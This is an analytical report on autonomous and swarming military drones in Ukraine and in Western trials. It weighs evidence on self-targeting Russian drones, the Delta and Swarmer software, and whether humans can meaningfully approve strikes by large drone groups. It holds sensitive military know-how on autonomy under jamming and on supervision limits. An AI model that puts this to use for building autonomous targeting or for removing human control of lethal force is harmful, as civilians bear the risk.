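The computer alone would be weak evidence of autonomous targeting. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model of computer in a Russian cruise missile in August, and a missile could use one just to navigate. The Zaporizhzhia case is fairly strong because it combines missing antennas, radio silence and a list of target types in the code.

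"Guided entirely by AI" still overstates the software's role, since people chose the petrol station. Kramer's account doesn't establish whether the software selected targets itself. It may have decided only which part of the station to hit, much as the upgraded Lancet reportedly aims for weak points on a vehicle that an operator has chosen. But if it would have attacked any propane tank it recognised, including one in a neighbouring yard, it was selecting targets.

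The three people died because the drone failed to navigate around a building, not because its software mistook them for something else. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same building.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) left out "civilian" and reported the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop, which is a much broader claim. CSIS's study of Russian drones had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but these may have been injuries or less well-documented deaths.

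Ukraine is testing similar weapons. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio link to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in occupied Crimea but wasn't mass-producing it. Fedorov is enthusiastic about robotic warfare and mentioned the drone's developer as a possible future employer, but as a recent minister he was in a position to know. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these tests.

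It is unclear how the tests fit Ukraine's rules. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Perhaps the rule covers regular operations but not experiments.

These remain exceptions. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be on a battlefield within a few years.

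### How jamming moved functions on board

Most of these weapons differ in how much of the flight they can complete after losing contact. Engineers moved functions on board roughly in the order that jamming made them necessary.

The final approach was the first part of the flight to be automated. Jammers are often near the things they protect, and a drone that descends behind trees or buildings can lose its signal even without jamming. By then the operator has usually seen the target, so the software only has to keep it in view, as it does on the Lancet and the Molniya.

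Navigation came next. When jamming covers a wide area, a drone may lose both its operator and its satellite positioning long before it reaches the target. It then has to navigate on its own, as the Zaporizhzhia drones did using stored pictures of the terrain. This is enough for attacking a fixed target such as a fuel depot.

If a vehicle has moved and the operator can no longer see the video, the drone has to recognise the vehicle by itself. The Bumblebee, an American-designed drone that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses, seems able to do this. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*, an interview published by LB.ua (2026), reports that the drone's software helps to distinguish one particular target within a base, locks on and completes the attack, with or without a pilot.

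The last step is selecting a target. Once software can recognise trucks, a person or the software must still decide which truck to attack, if any. While the V2U had a modem, a person could have made that decision at least some of the time. Russia's removal of the modem was a small technical change, but it left the decision to the software, even if the code stayed the same.

This order describes when each capability became routine, though some experiments came earlier. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukraine tested weapons that select their own targets in 2024, when terminal guidance was still fairly new. Meduza reported in August 2026 that both sides had used machine vision at scale only for the final stage, after an operator had chosen the target.

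An army short of soldiers would have reasons to automate even if its radios were never jammed. Bondar and Mande estimate in a paper for CSIS that hitting one target with one piloted drone takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Pilots have also become prime targets.

### "Fully autonomous" but not "end-to-end"

Bondar and Mande seem to contradict themselves about whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous weapons. They write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

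The two statements use different thresholds. End-to-end autonomy here means that a weapon is given a goal, then plans a route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. A commander might order such a weapon to stop supplies from reaching a town, and it would decide whether to attack the bridge or the lorries. A fully autonomous system appears to mean something like the V2U, which needs no operator after launch but flies a mission people have planned and looks for types of object they have chosen. CSIS's study of Russian drones makes the same distinction when it describes the result as "functional independence" rather than comprehensive autonomy.

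The usual US definition of a fully autonomous weapon doesn't require autonomy from end to end, so the V2U can meet it without being autonomous at every stage. The older Harpy meets it too.

The incident of May 2025 fits the explanation less well, unless operators redirected the seven drones over the modems. If the drones abandoned their mission, assessed a new target and coordinated an attack among themselves, they would have come close to the higher threshold.

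### What battlefield reports cannot show

None of these cases shows how often the machines attack the wrong thing. Calculating that would require knowing how many drones an army launched and what each one detected, ignored and hit. If investigators found 20 strikes by self-targeting drones, two of them on civilian vehicles, the error rate per strike would be 10 percent. But they couldn't tell from the wreckage how many civilian vehicles the drones had encountered. The drones would have attacked 0.2 percent of those vehicles if they encountered 1,000, but half of them if they encountered only four.

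The army that launches the drones may not know either. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Gerald Mako points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings. That makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. The defenders have the debris, but it comes mostly from drones that crashed or failed to explode, which may not be typical.

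A witness usually can't tell which mode was on either. A captured drone can narrow this down, since one without an antenna had no remote pilot and one without a capable computer could have recognised little on its own. According to CSIS, Ukrainian specialists examined Russia's larger Orion drone, which its manufacturer had advertised as increasingly autonomous, and found no advanced onboard computer of the kind that autonomy software normally needs. But if a drone has both an antenna and a capable computer, investigators could learn only from its logs or its crew whether a person or the software selected the target.

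Human approval of a strike may mean little even when it is confirmed. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is largely an illusion. His claim can't be checked against combat reports, since they don't record how long an operator looked at the screen before approving a strike.

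## What combat shows about machines that coordinate with each other

Three drones that reach a trench together may be coordinated by three pilots talking over headsets, a schedule written the day before, or software that lets the drones adjust to one another. These methods look the same from the ground, but in Ukraine, at least, accounts of the crews and their software distinguish them. People there still do most of the coordinating, and shared software helps them exchange information faster. The machines coordinate among themselves only in small groups.

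### The people behind each drone

Bondar and Mande estimate in their CSIS paper that hitting one target with one piloted drone takes three to six people. Three piloted drones sent against one position could therefore occupy nine to 18 people, or fewer if they share a commander and an engineer. These figures cover only the teams that carry out the strike. Robert Tollast points out in his RUSI commentary that each drone operator also depends on drivers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly.

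Ukraine is short of soldiers for all these jobs. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that frontline units often have only 50 to 60 percent of the troops they are supposed to have, and some have 30 percent. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, by Bondar and Mande's count. An army in this position can help its crews share information faster or let the machines do some of the coordinating, and Ukraine has gone much further with the first.

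### How Delta grew from a map

In 2014 a group of Ukrainian volunteers called Aerorozvidka began using reconnaissance drones to help artillery in the east of the country. Information from the drones reached the gunners through a chain of radio calls, often after the target had gone, according to the New York Times article *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026). To solve this, the group began work in 2016 on Delta, a digital map on which soldiers could mark targets for others to see.

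The army largely resisted Delta for years. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, one of the group's founders worked from a headquarters in nearly encircled Kyiv and used Delta to combine intelligence with tips from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses. The defence ministry took over the system in 2023. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the government ordered every level of the armed forces to exchange operational data only through Delta.

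Delta now combines drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts, acoustic sensors, fixed cameras, intelligence from allies and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Each object on the map comes with an image and the name of whoever reported it, so a drone crew can ask that person whether a vehicle is still there. Users were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month by late 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, which compares Delta with a long-delayed American plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the military services.

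Several programs connected to the map automate parts of the work. One, Avengers, searches video for vehicles and equipment. Another identifies drones as friendly or hostile. The messaging service can alert users when something changes in a chosen area. A scheduling program called Mission Control helps drone crews avoid jamming each other or competing for radio frequencies, though crews still enter the time, place and purpose of each flight themselves. They were using it to plan around 106,000 missions a month.

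### What Delta leaves to people

The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, by James Andreasen, gives the most detailed description of how people and software divide the work. Andreasen is a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission that supports Ukraine. In his account, Avengers flags a probable vehicle in a crew's video. A person looks at the image, classifies the object only as precisely as the evidence allows (perhaps just "car") and publishes it on the map. A local commander then decides whether to attack it.

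The ministry's figures for Avengers suggest why it keeps a person at this stage. The program is supposed to find 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. It would still miss the other 30 percent, and the 70 percent figure doesn't measure how often it mistakes something else, such as a tractor, for a military vehicle.

Méheut and Konovalova watched one strike from an underground command post. A red frame appeared on a screen around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and Delta placed a marker on the map for all nearby units. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first drone missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

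In this strike, Delta gave the target's position to human crews, and an officer brought in the extra teams. Delta did not command the drones, though the same article's description of it as distributing targets to thousands of them could give that impression. This is the lowest of the four steps for grading groups of machines, however many pilots Delta connects. That may change, as the defence ministry's AI centre has built SPECTR, an assistant that answers commanders' questions, and commanders will soon be able to test it when planning attacks.

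Sharing information faster can still make a large difference. A battalion chief of staff told the Times that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a report of an enemy position, and now come after three to five. He was describing his own experience, not a measured average. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applied his figure to drone strikes, although he was talking about artillery.

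Andreasen, who wants the US Army to license the Delta system, also reports that a platoon-sized Ukrainian team using it stopped an American armoured brigade during an exercise in Germany. The Ukrainians also had practised crews and the authority to act without asking a distant headquarters, so Delta alone doesn't explain the result.

Delta depends on a connection to servers abroad, where its data is protected from Russian missiles. Soldiers at the front often connect through Starlink satellites. A crew that loses the connection also loses its current picture of the battlefield, and most of its drones cannot rebuild that picture by communicating with each other.

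### Russian equivalents

Russia is building its own version of Delta, called Svod. Its drone units already use Glaz/Groza, software that civilians developed to meet demand from the front. Bondar and Mande write that Moscow has in effect shelved a far more ambitious command system, some twenty years old, in favour of such practical tools. Viktor Kevliuk, a Ukrainian defence analyst, wrote in LB.ua in November 2026 that Russia is organising a new branch of drone forces around a single digital network. Bondar told the Times that Ukraine still has an edge. Neither Russian program seems to have public figures like those for Delta, so her judgement is hard to check.

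Russian machines also cooperate physically, with Orlan reconnaissance drones carrying small piloted attack drones towards the front. This saves the small drones' batteries and extends their range. In August 2025, Ukrainian forces reported shooting down an Orlan with two attack drones on board for the first time, according to the Institute for the Study of War. People still decide where both the carrier and the attack drones go.

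### One operator and a group of cargo drones

Ukraine has begun using groups of drones controlled by one operator for deliveries. *Multi-drone control* (2026), a November announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes how the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates the drones' routes so that they don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes.

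The software coordinates the drones' routes, but the ministry's announcement doesn't mention the drones reassigning work among themselves. The ministry claims that flying without GPS makes them invulnerable to electronic warfare, which is too strong because they also rely on what it calls secure communications. It also says the technology doubled one assault battalion's deliveries within a month, but doesn't give the number of deliveries or say whether the battalion also received more drones.

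### The reported swarm in Gaza

The first reported use of a drone swarm in combat was by Israel's military, against rocket launch sites in Gaza in May 2021. Public accounts credited artificial intelligence with linking the drones, but don't seem to establish how much the drones coordinated on their own. "Swarm" could have meant anything from several drones sharing video to a group that divided up the search without a central controller. The case shows little more than that an army was willing to use linked drones in a real operation.

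### Swarmer's groups of three

The evidence is better for software from Swarmer, a company founded in 2023 by Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on Ukrainian missions that used the software. Most later accounts repeat that article, so they don't confirm one another. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* identifies the newspaper's sources as a senior Ukrainian officer and company representatives. Analysts called these missions the first known regular use of swarm technology in war. Ukrainian forces had first used the technology about a year earlier to lay mines, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

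*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an undated article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the fullest summary. A typical group has three drones, one for reconnaissance and two bombers that can carry up to 25 small bombs each. The crew also has three members: a planner, a navigator and an operator. The two sides divide the work as follows:

- *The operator* sets the zone to search, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission.
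- *The drones* settle which bomber strikes first and when, using their distance from the target, remaining battery power and remaining bombs. They avoid collisions and continue attacking until their software recognises that the target has been destroyed.

The drones can change the order of attack without asking the crew, for example if the nearer bomber has a weak battery. They need this ability because the operator can transmit to them only once a minute, a limit meant to reduce enemy interference. The software can't make them dodge if someone shoots at them.

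The count for Swarmer is three people for three drones, far fewer per drone than the three to six people Bondar and Mande count for one. The real difference is probably smaller, because the Swarmer count doesn't include anyone who prepares the bombs, while Bondar and Mande's includes an engineer.

Accounts differ on whether the drones also choose their targets. The headline of Cherevko (2025), *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, implies that they do. According to The Decoder, the operator marks only an area, and the drones decide how and when to attack. That would probably make the group an autonomous weapon under the US definition, whereas it would be semi-autonomous if the operator picked each target, however much the drones coordinated. DeepLearning.AI's more detailed account supports the view that the operator picks the targets, and Swarmer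 says people approve strikes, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

Even the source of the best-known quotation is uncertain. DeepLearning.AI attributes "You set the target and they do the rest" to an officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times, but Ukraine's Arms Monitor attributes almost the same words to Kupriienko, the chief executive. If the words are Kupriienko's, they are a sales pitch rather than a user's testimony.

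The groups are also small. Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 drones and had tested it with 25. Kabachynskyi's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Firm Swarmer Eyes Nasdaq IPO After 15M Funding Boost* reports the company's claim that some real deployments have involved more than ten. Going from three drones to hundreds is difficult partly because the number of possible communication links grows much faster than the number of drones. Three drones have three possible pairs, 25 have 300 and 690 have 237,705. Engineers can reduce the load by having each drone exchange data only with its neighbours, but the load was already a problem in small groups. SAN notes that early missions overloaded the networks.

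### Why a mass attack is not a swarm

Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), by Artem Veselov, argues that most of Russia's bigger attacks, which journalists often call swarms, are just large salvos, because each drone generally follows a route planners set before launch.

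The difference between a salvo and a swarm would show when drones are lost. Suppose planners send 100 drones against 20 targets, five to each, and the defenders shoot down all five sent to a power station. In a salvo, the other 95 continue to their own targets and the power station survives. In a swarm, the remaining drones would detect the loss and some would change course to attack the power station. Veselov finds no public evidence of hundreds of Shaheds doing anything like this.

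A salvo can saturate a defence even if its drones do not communicate with each other. Russia varies the drones' routes and altitudes and adds decoys, so Ukraine has to track many objects at once and fire interceptors at some that carry no warhead. Planners can also time drones to arrive together from several directions, which looks like cooperation to people on the ground.

Tollast refers to evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, and blames a lack of mission-planning software. He gives no figures, and stronger defences around the targets of the biggest attacks could also explain the difference. If he is right, better planning on the ground would recover some of the lost efficiency without any communication between the drones.

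The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 flew in a group of about six without transmitting, so they could not have been coordinating by radio during the flight. Unless they were following each other with their cameras, they stayed together because someone had given them similar routes. Each drone may have been highly autonomous, but that is not evidence that they were operating as a swarm.

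Veselov adds that some Russian decoys may now relay communications during complex raids. A swarm would need such links, but a relay can just as easily carry video back to a human pilot.

### "Battlefield staple" or no meaningful scale

DeepLearning.AI's article calls drones that coordinate autonomously "a battlefield staple in Ukraine", but Tollast wrote in 2026 that swarms "have not been used on any meaningful scale" there. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a swarm, as four cases show.

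| Case | Number of drones | Who directs them in flight | Do they divide work among themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Shahed attack | Hundreds | Mostly nobody, since planners set the routes | No public evidence |
| Operation Spiderweb | 117 | One pilot per drone | No |
| Ukrainian cargo group | Not published | One operator | Not reported |
| Swarmer group | Usually three | One operator, who can intervene | Yes, in timing and order of attack |

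The first two cases qualify as swarms if the term means any large number of drones, and the last two qualify if it means several machines under one operator. Only Swarmer's group qualifies if the drones must adjust to one another, and no case qualifies if they must also be numerous. Tollast calls Spiderweb "swarm-like", while Veselov says its drones had no collective intelligence and credits the result to 18 months of human planning.

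But choosing a definition doesn't make both statements true. "Staple" means that something is common, while the article's subtitle says that Ukraine "experiments with small groups". One unit's 100 or so missions are a tiny share of the roughly 1.27 million a year that crews were planning in Mission Control. Even if 50 units had each flown 100 Swarmer missions in a year, those 5,000 missions would be about 0.4 percent of the total. The total includes reconnaissance flights, so the share of attacks would be higher, but probably still small. Euromaidan Press describes swarms as far harder to build than expected, despite those missions.

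Tollast's statement fits the evidence better, provided "meaningful scale" refers to the number and size of the groups. If the Journal's sources are right, small groups of drones have coordinated attacks in combat since about 2024, with a person still ordering the strikes. Neither Swarmer nor the defence ministry seems to have published a count of missions by group size, so we cannot tell whether the groups are getting larger.

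## What trials show about one person directing many drones

Drones that coordinate in combat usually work in groups of three. In trials, one operator has directed more than 150 machines, but they faced no real enemy.

### From a few drones to a hundred

RUSI traces the idea to experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006, when military interest centred on protecting convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan from roadside bombs. A computer on the ground fed data to a few drones, which cooperated to some extent in watching an area. The experiments took weeks to plan, and the drones could process little data on board.

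In 2015 researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, controlled 50 drones from one ground station. In October 2016 three US fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake in California. Each drone weighs 290 grams and flies for about 20 minutes. The Pentagon said the drones shared a distributed "brain" and had no leader. If that is accurate, they coordinated as a distributed swarm. But nine years later Bates and Quick wrote that they had seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere. A short flight over a test range doesn't show that a group could reorganise itself in battle, which may be why they didn't count the Perdix test.

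### OFFSET

The best documented large trial is the last exercise of OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021 two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, sent small flying and driving robots into a mock town of about 45 buildings at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The robots had to search the town, get past its defences and secure "high-value targets".

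Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for people, bombs and clues. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up what the tag represented. Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "disable" any robot that came too close.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by a Northrop Grumman team, reports that one operator ran 174 robots at once. The operator used a mouse to draw search areas and routes on a map, then chose what the robots should do there. One opening plan needed nine such commands. Three fixed-wing aircraft began scanning the town, quadcopters followed a minute later, and ground robots set off a minute after that. In one run with 100 robots, the robots found 600 tags in about 20 minutes.

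The operator worked with a commander who decided what to do next, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, an officer who ran operations in the field, and eight or nine others who handled logistics and safety. That makes 12 or 13 people, or about 14 robots per person. Bondar and Mande estimate that one piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, so this crew was still far smaller per machine, although its robots were unarmed and the crew was not under fire.

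The robots also did only part of the mission. The ground robots couldn't position themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly carried out the first phase, deployment and reconnaissance. All commands went through one program on the ground, and if it failed, nobody could direct the robots. The robots were therefore a group controlled by one operator rather than a distributed swarm. At an earlier exercise, the team had tried a more distributed method, in which robots bid for tasks among themselves and could take one on even when they could communicate only with other robots.

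Space, as well as an operator's attention, limits the size of a group. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes the difficulty of launching up to 250 vehicles from a small area when satellite positioning errors make each vehicle's location uncertain. Robots blocked one another and couldn't start their tasks.

### The trials of 2026

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge project used far fewer drones but armed them with real explosives. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that troops launched four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks on 8 January at Camp Blanding in Florida. One drone led the other three to their targets, which blew up almost simultaneously. A single operator commanded all four drones. A defence official, when asked, didn't specify whether the drones had used AI.

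Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* dates the strike to 13 January and reports that Auterion, which supplied the software, called it a world first for lethal operations in which one person directs several small drones. This claim is doubtful because Ukrainian crews had reportedly been using Swarmer's software in real attacks for more than a year.

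The project's next event, in June, was meant to be harder. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), companies had to fly at least four drones at a time. The Pentagon wanted groups that mixed drones and software from different makers, needed little intervention from the operator, could keep working after losing any drone, and could navigate and communicate under jamming. In its invitation, the Pentagon admitted that the United States lacked both the inventory and the doctrine for massed, coordinated robots. Lockheed Martin says it successfully demonstrated its swarm software at the event, but gives no results.

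The British Army's 2026 experiment was mainly about sharing data. It seems to be the trial mentioned earlier, in which soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets in English woodland. *Strength in swarms* (British Army, 2026) describes three weeks near Copehill Down, a training village in southern England. British, American and Australian troops prepared for two weeks, then took turns flying missions. Information collected by a British swarm went to a British server, which passed it to the American and Australian servers. This is useful to allied commanders, but it doesn't show that drones from different countries can divide up work in flight.

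The army hasn't published the number of drones. It plans to add computer-generated drones next year to match the size of a real combat swarm, which suggests that this year's groups were smaller.

| Trial | Machines | Task | People's role | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2006 | A few | Watching an area | Weeks of planning | None reported |
| Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 | Group flight | One ground station | None reported |
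| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | Group flight after release from jets | No pilot for each drone | None reported |
| OFFSET, Northrop Grumman team, 2021 | 174 | Searching a mock town | One operator, supported by 11 or 12 others | Tags that could "disable" robots |
| Swarm Forge, January 2026 | 4 | Striking inflatable tanks | One operator | None reported |
| British Army, 2026 | Not published | Sharing data, recognising objects | Soldiers set rules in advance | None reported |

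None of these accounts reports deliberate jamming or a live opponent trying to defeat the drones. OFFSET came closest, because its organisers changed some of the tags between runs and its radio network often failed by accident. But every tag was of a type the robots' software was built to read, so the robots never had to recognise an unfamiliar object.

### What the organisers control

The organisers of a trial choose the targets, the weather limits and the moment to stop. At OFFSET, "disabled" drones flew back to the launch area, where a person walked among them and revived them with a Bluetooth device, and other staff changed the batteries. This help let the teams practise for hours, but the exercise therefore doesn't show how long a group of drones would last against an enemy that destroys them.

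Some trials are also staged for an audience. Root's *184th Wing Point Defense Battle Lab tests autonomous drone swarms* describes a demonstration that a US Air National Guard unit and a company put on for Kansas state leaders in May 2026. OFFSET also had a day for distinguished visitors. That morning, the Raytheon team aimed to launch every working robot at once and keep as many as possible moving for half an hour. This is a good way to impress visitors but not necessarily to search a town.

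A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. If each of the three Swarm Forge drones had only a 50 percent chance of hitting its tank, all three would hit one time in eight. Outsiders could estimate the real rate only if the Pentagon published the failures along with the successes, ideally from many runs under the same conditions. Those results would show how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one only if the trials included civilian vehicles that the software had not been prepared for.

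### The fan-out estimate

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise to a required standard the fan-out. The usual estimate depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to give it new instructions:

machines per operator ≈ 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can direct 1 + 60/10 = 7 drones. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to attend to the six others.

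In his RUSI commentary, Tollast mentions a 2007 study predicting that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. He adds that 100 is possible today. He doesn't name the study, so it is hard to check what the five vehicles were supposed to be doing. Under the formula, controlling five vehicles requires each to work alone for four times as long as it needs attention, for example 40 seconds against 10. Controlling 100 requires a ratio of 99, so a drone that needs 10 seconds of attention must work alone for 16 and a half minutes.

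Automating routine problems is one way to let one person direct more drones. Julie Adams of Oregon State University, who worked on the Raytheon team's system, gives batteries as an example in the university's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* A typical drone's battery lasts about 20 minutes. With 100 drones in the air, one would run low every 12 seconds on average, and an operator who had to deal with each one would have time for little else. Her team's drones called for a replacement and flew home without involving the operator.

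The other way is to give one instruction to many machines. Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play in American football, then adjusting it to the weather and the defence. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to instruct a group of 20 drones, which then work on their own for a minute. By the formula, the operator could direct three groups, or 60 drones. So the 2007 prediction and the later trials could both be right, if the prediction was about directing vehicles one at a time.

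The formula leaves out the time it takes to remember what a drone was doing. If that adds five seconds to each 10-second interaction, the operator can handle five drones instead of seven. The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. In war they may all need it at once, because a jammer affects every drone in the area. If an operator has seven drones in the air and jamming cuts the neglect time from 60 seconds to 10, the estimate falls from seven drones to two. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that fan-out varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that a universal number is impractical.

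### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!", based on the Raytheon team's work at Fort Campbell. The study covered two commanders over 12 shifts, four of which used only simulated robots because of rain. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could start a prepared plan or give new orders to individual robots or groups of them.

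A chest strap measured each commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while other sensors recorded speech and noise. Every five seconds, software used these data to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were in the overload range, which amounts to 31 minutes out of nearly 17 hours. The longest unbroken overload, at four minutes and 15 seconds, came while the radio network was failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated robots, so the size of the group was probably not the cause. On the visitors' day, 16 percent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes were in the overload range, compared with about 5 percent for the rest of that shift.

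The commanders' comments also suggest that breakdowns were harder to handle than the number of robots. One said "We were flying blind" of a period when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. Both said that picking individual robots for a task affected their workload, and one called it tedious and prone to error.

These results are weaker evidence for the "Yes!" than they seem. Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week, so they were about as skilled as any operator could be. Adams and her co-authors were also evaluating a system their own team had built.

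The figure of 100 also needs qualifying, because in the three shifts that the study describes in detail, no commander working alone sent out 100 physical robots. On the visitors' day there were 91, and the commander reached a total of 103 different robots only after the team added 30 simulated ones. The team planned to use 118 the next day, but the radio network kept failing and they eventually restarted with 81. Two commanders shared the 140 physical robots in the largest shift. Northrop Grumman's 174 is better evidence that one person can direct more than 100 real machines, though that team didn't publish comparable measurements of workload.

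The workload estimates have weaknesses too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used an average from a model of a different task for visual workload, even though the commander's job was largely visual. Stress also seems to have inflated some estimates by raising heart and breathing rates.

A manageable workload doesn't show that the commanders judged well, which matters more for weapons. The study didn't measure how often they overlooked something or accepted a software mistake. The tags made mistakes unusually rare, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the workload might increase with software that misidentifies real objects or reports how confident it is. They had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the robots often lost contact. Without usable video, a commander can't check whether a robot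 has identified its target correctly.

Based on the study, experts can probably keep a large group of mostly self-managing robots busy for hours without lasting overload. It is still unknown whether an ordinary soldier could do the same, or would notice if one robot in 100 was heading for the wrong target.

### Attention and trust

Hunt and colleagues tested attention more directly, with 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to report its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, 16 people watched groups of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched groups of 8 to 24, and the number changed by up to 16.

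Small changes in the number of drones had little effect on accuracy, but they did affect how hard the task felt. Participants tended to find a group that had just shrunk slightly at least as hard as one that had been that size all along, and a group that had just grown slightly at least as easy. When the number changed by eight or more, these differences in perceived difficulty faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

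If this holds in combat, an operator losing drones one by one may not find the remaining ones much easier to watch, and may miss more when a large group of reinforcements arrives. That is far from certain, because the effects were modest and the participants only had to notice a missing dot. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring, leaving the person to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

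The more the software does, the more the operator has to trust it. In the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites, people who only had to approve a computer's recommendation did worse when it was wrong. In OFFSET, by contrast, one commander rightly distrusted the software that allocated robots to tasks, having realised that it would "happily dish out virtual and real platforms". The commander had orders to launch only simulated drones, because a real one taking off by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander therefore picked the drones by hand, which was safe but slow, and later described such work as being "red lined". An operator under fire, with 100 drones and no time to spare, would have a strong reason to let the software choose.

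### A hundred approvals

If 100 drones each find a target at about the same time, and a person takes 10 seconds to review each one and approve the attack, the whole list takes 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes. A drone with a 20-minute battery might not last that long after flying to the area. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel more than eight kilometres in that time.

An army that wants all the attacks approved within a minute could use 17 people, but then it loses much of the saving in staff that made the group of drones attractive. Otherwise it has to approve attacks in batches, delegate approval to software or drop approval altogether.

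Giving the operator a veto doesn't solve the problem of supervising many drones at once. If 100 drones start a 10-second countdown to attack at the same time, the operator has a tenth of a second to decide whether to veto each one. This is formally level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but in practice the drones act first and the operator finds out afterwards, which is level 7. Increasing the number of drones reduces the operator's control even though the weapons and their software stay the same.

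However, the pressure comes from the pace of the attacks rather than the number of drones. If the same 100 attacks are spread over three hours, one comes up every 108 seconds, and a single person can give each 10 seconds or even a minute. Most drones in a large group may also be searching, relaying messages or acting as decoys, which do not require strike approval. An army could therefore keep individual approval by limiting how many drones attack at once, but the group would then be less able to saturate a defence.

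### Approving a group of targets

Grouping targets saves the most time. If each decision takes 10 seconds and covers ten targets, one person can decide on 100 targets in less than two minutes. Whether such a decision involves real judgment depends mainly on what the ten targets have in common.

Suppose an officer sees ten tanks in a column in one clear video. The evidence for each tank is largely the same, so one careful look may be enough for all ten. Now suppose the software lists ten objects it has found in ten different places, and the officer approves the list in 10 seconds. If the software is right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. With one second for each object, the officer probably won't find an error.

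If an officer approving a whole column at once mistakes a convoy of evacuees for an enemy unit, the mistake applies to every vehicle in it. Group approval therefore needs more time per decision than approval of a single target, and a 10-second limit seems hard to justify for either.

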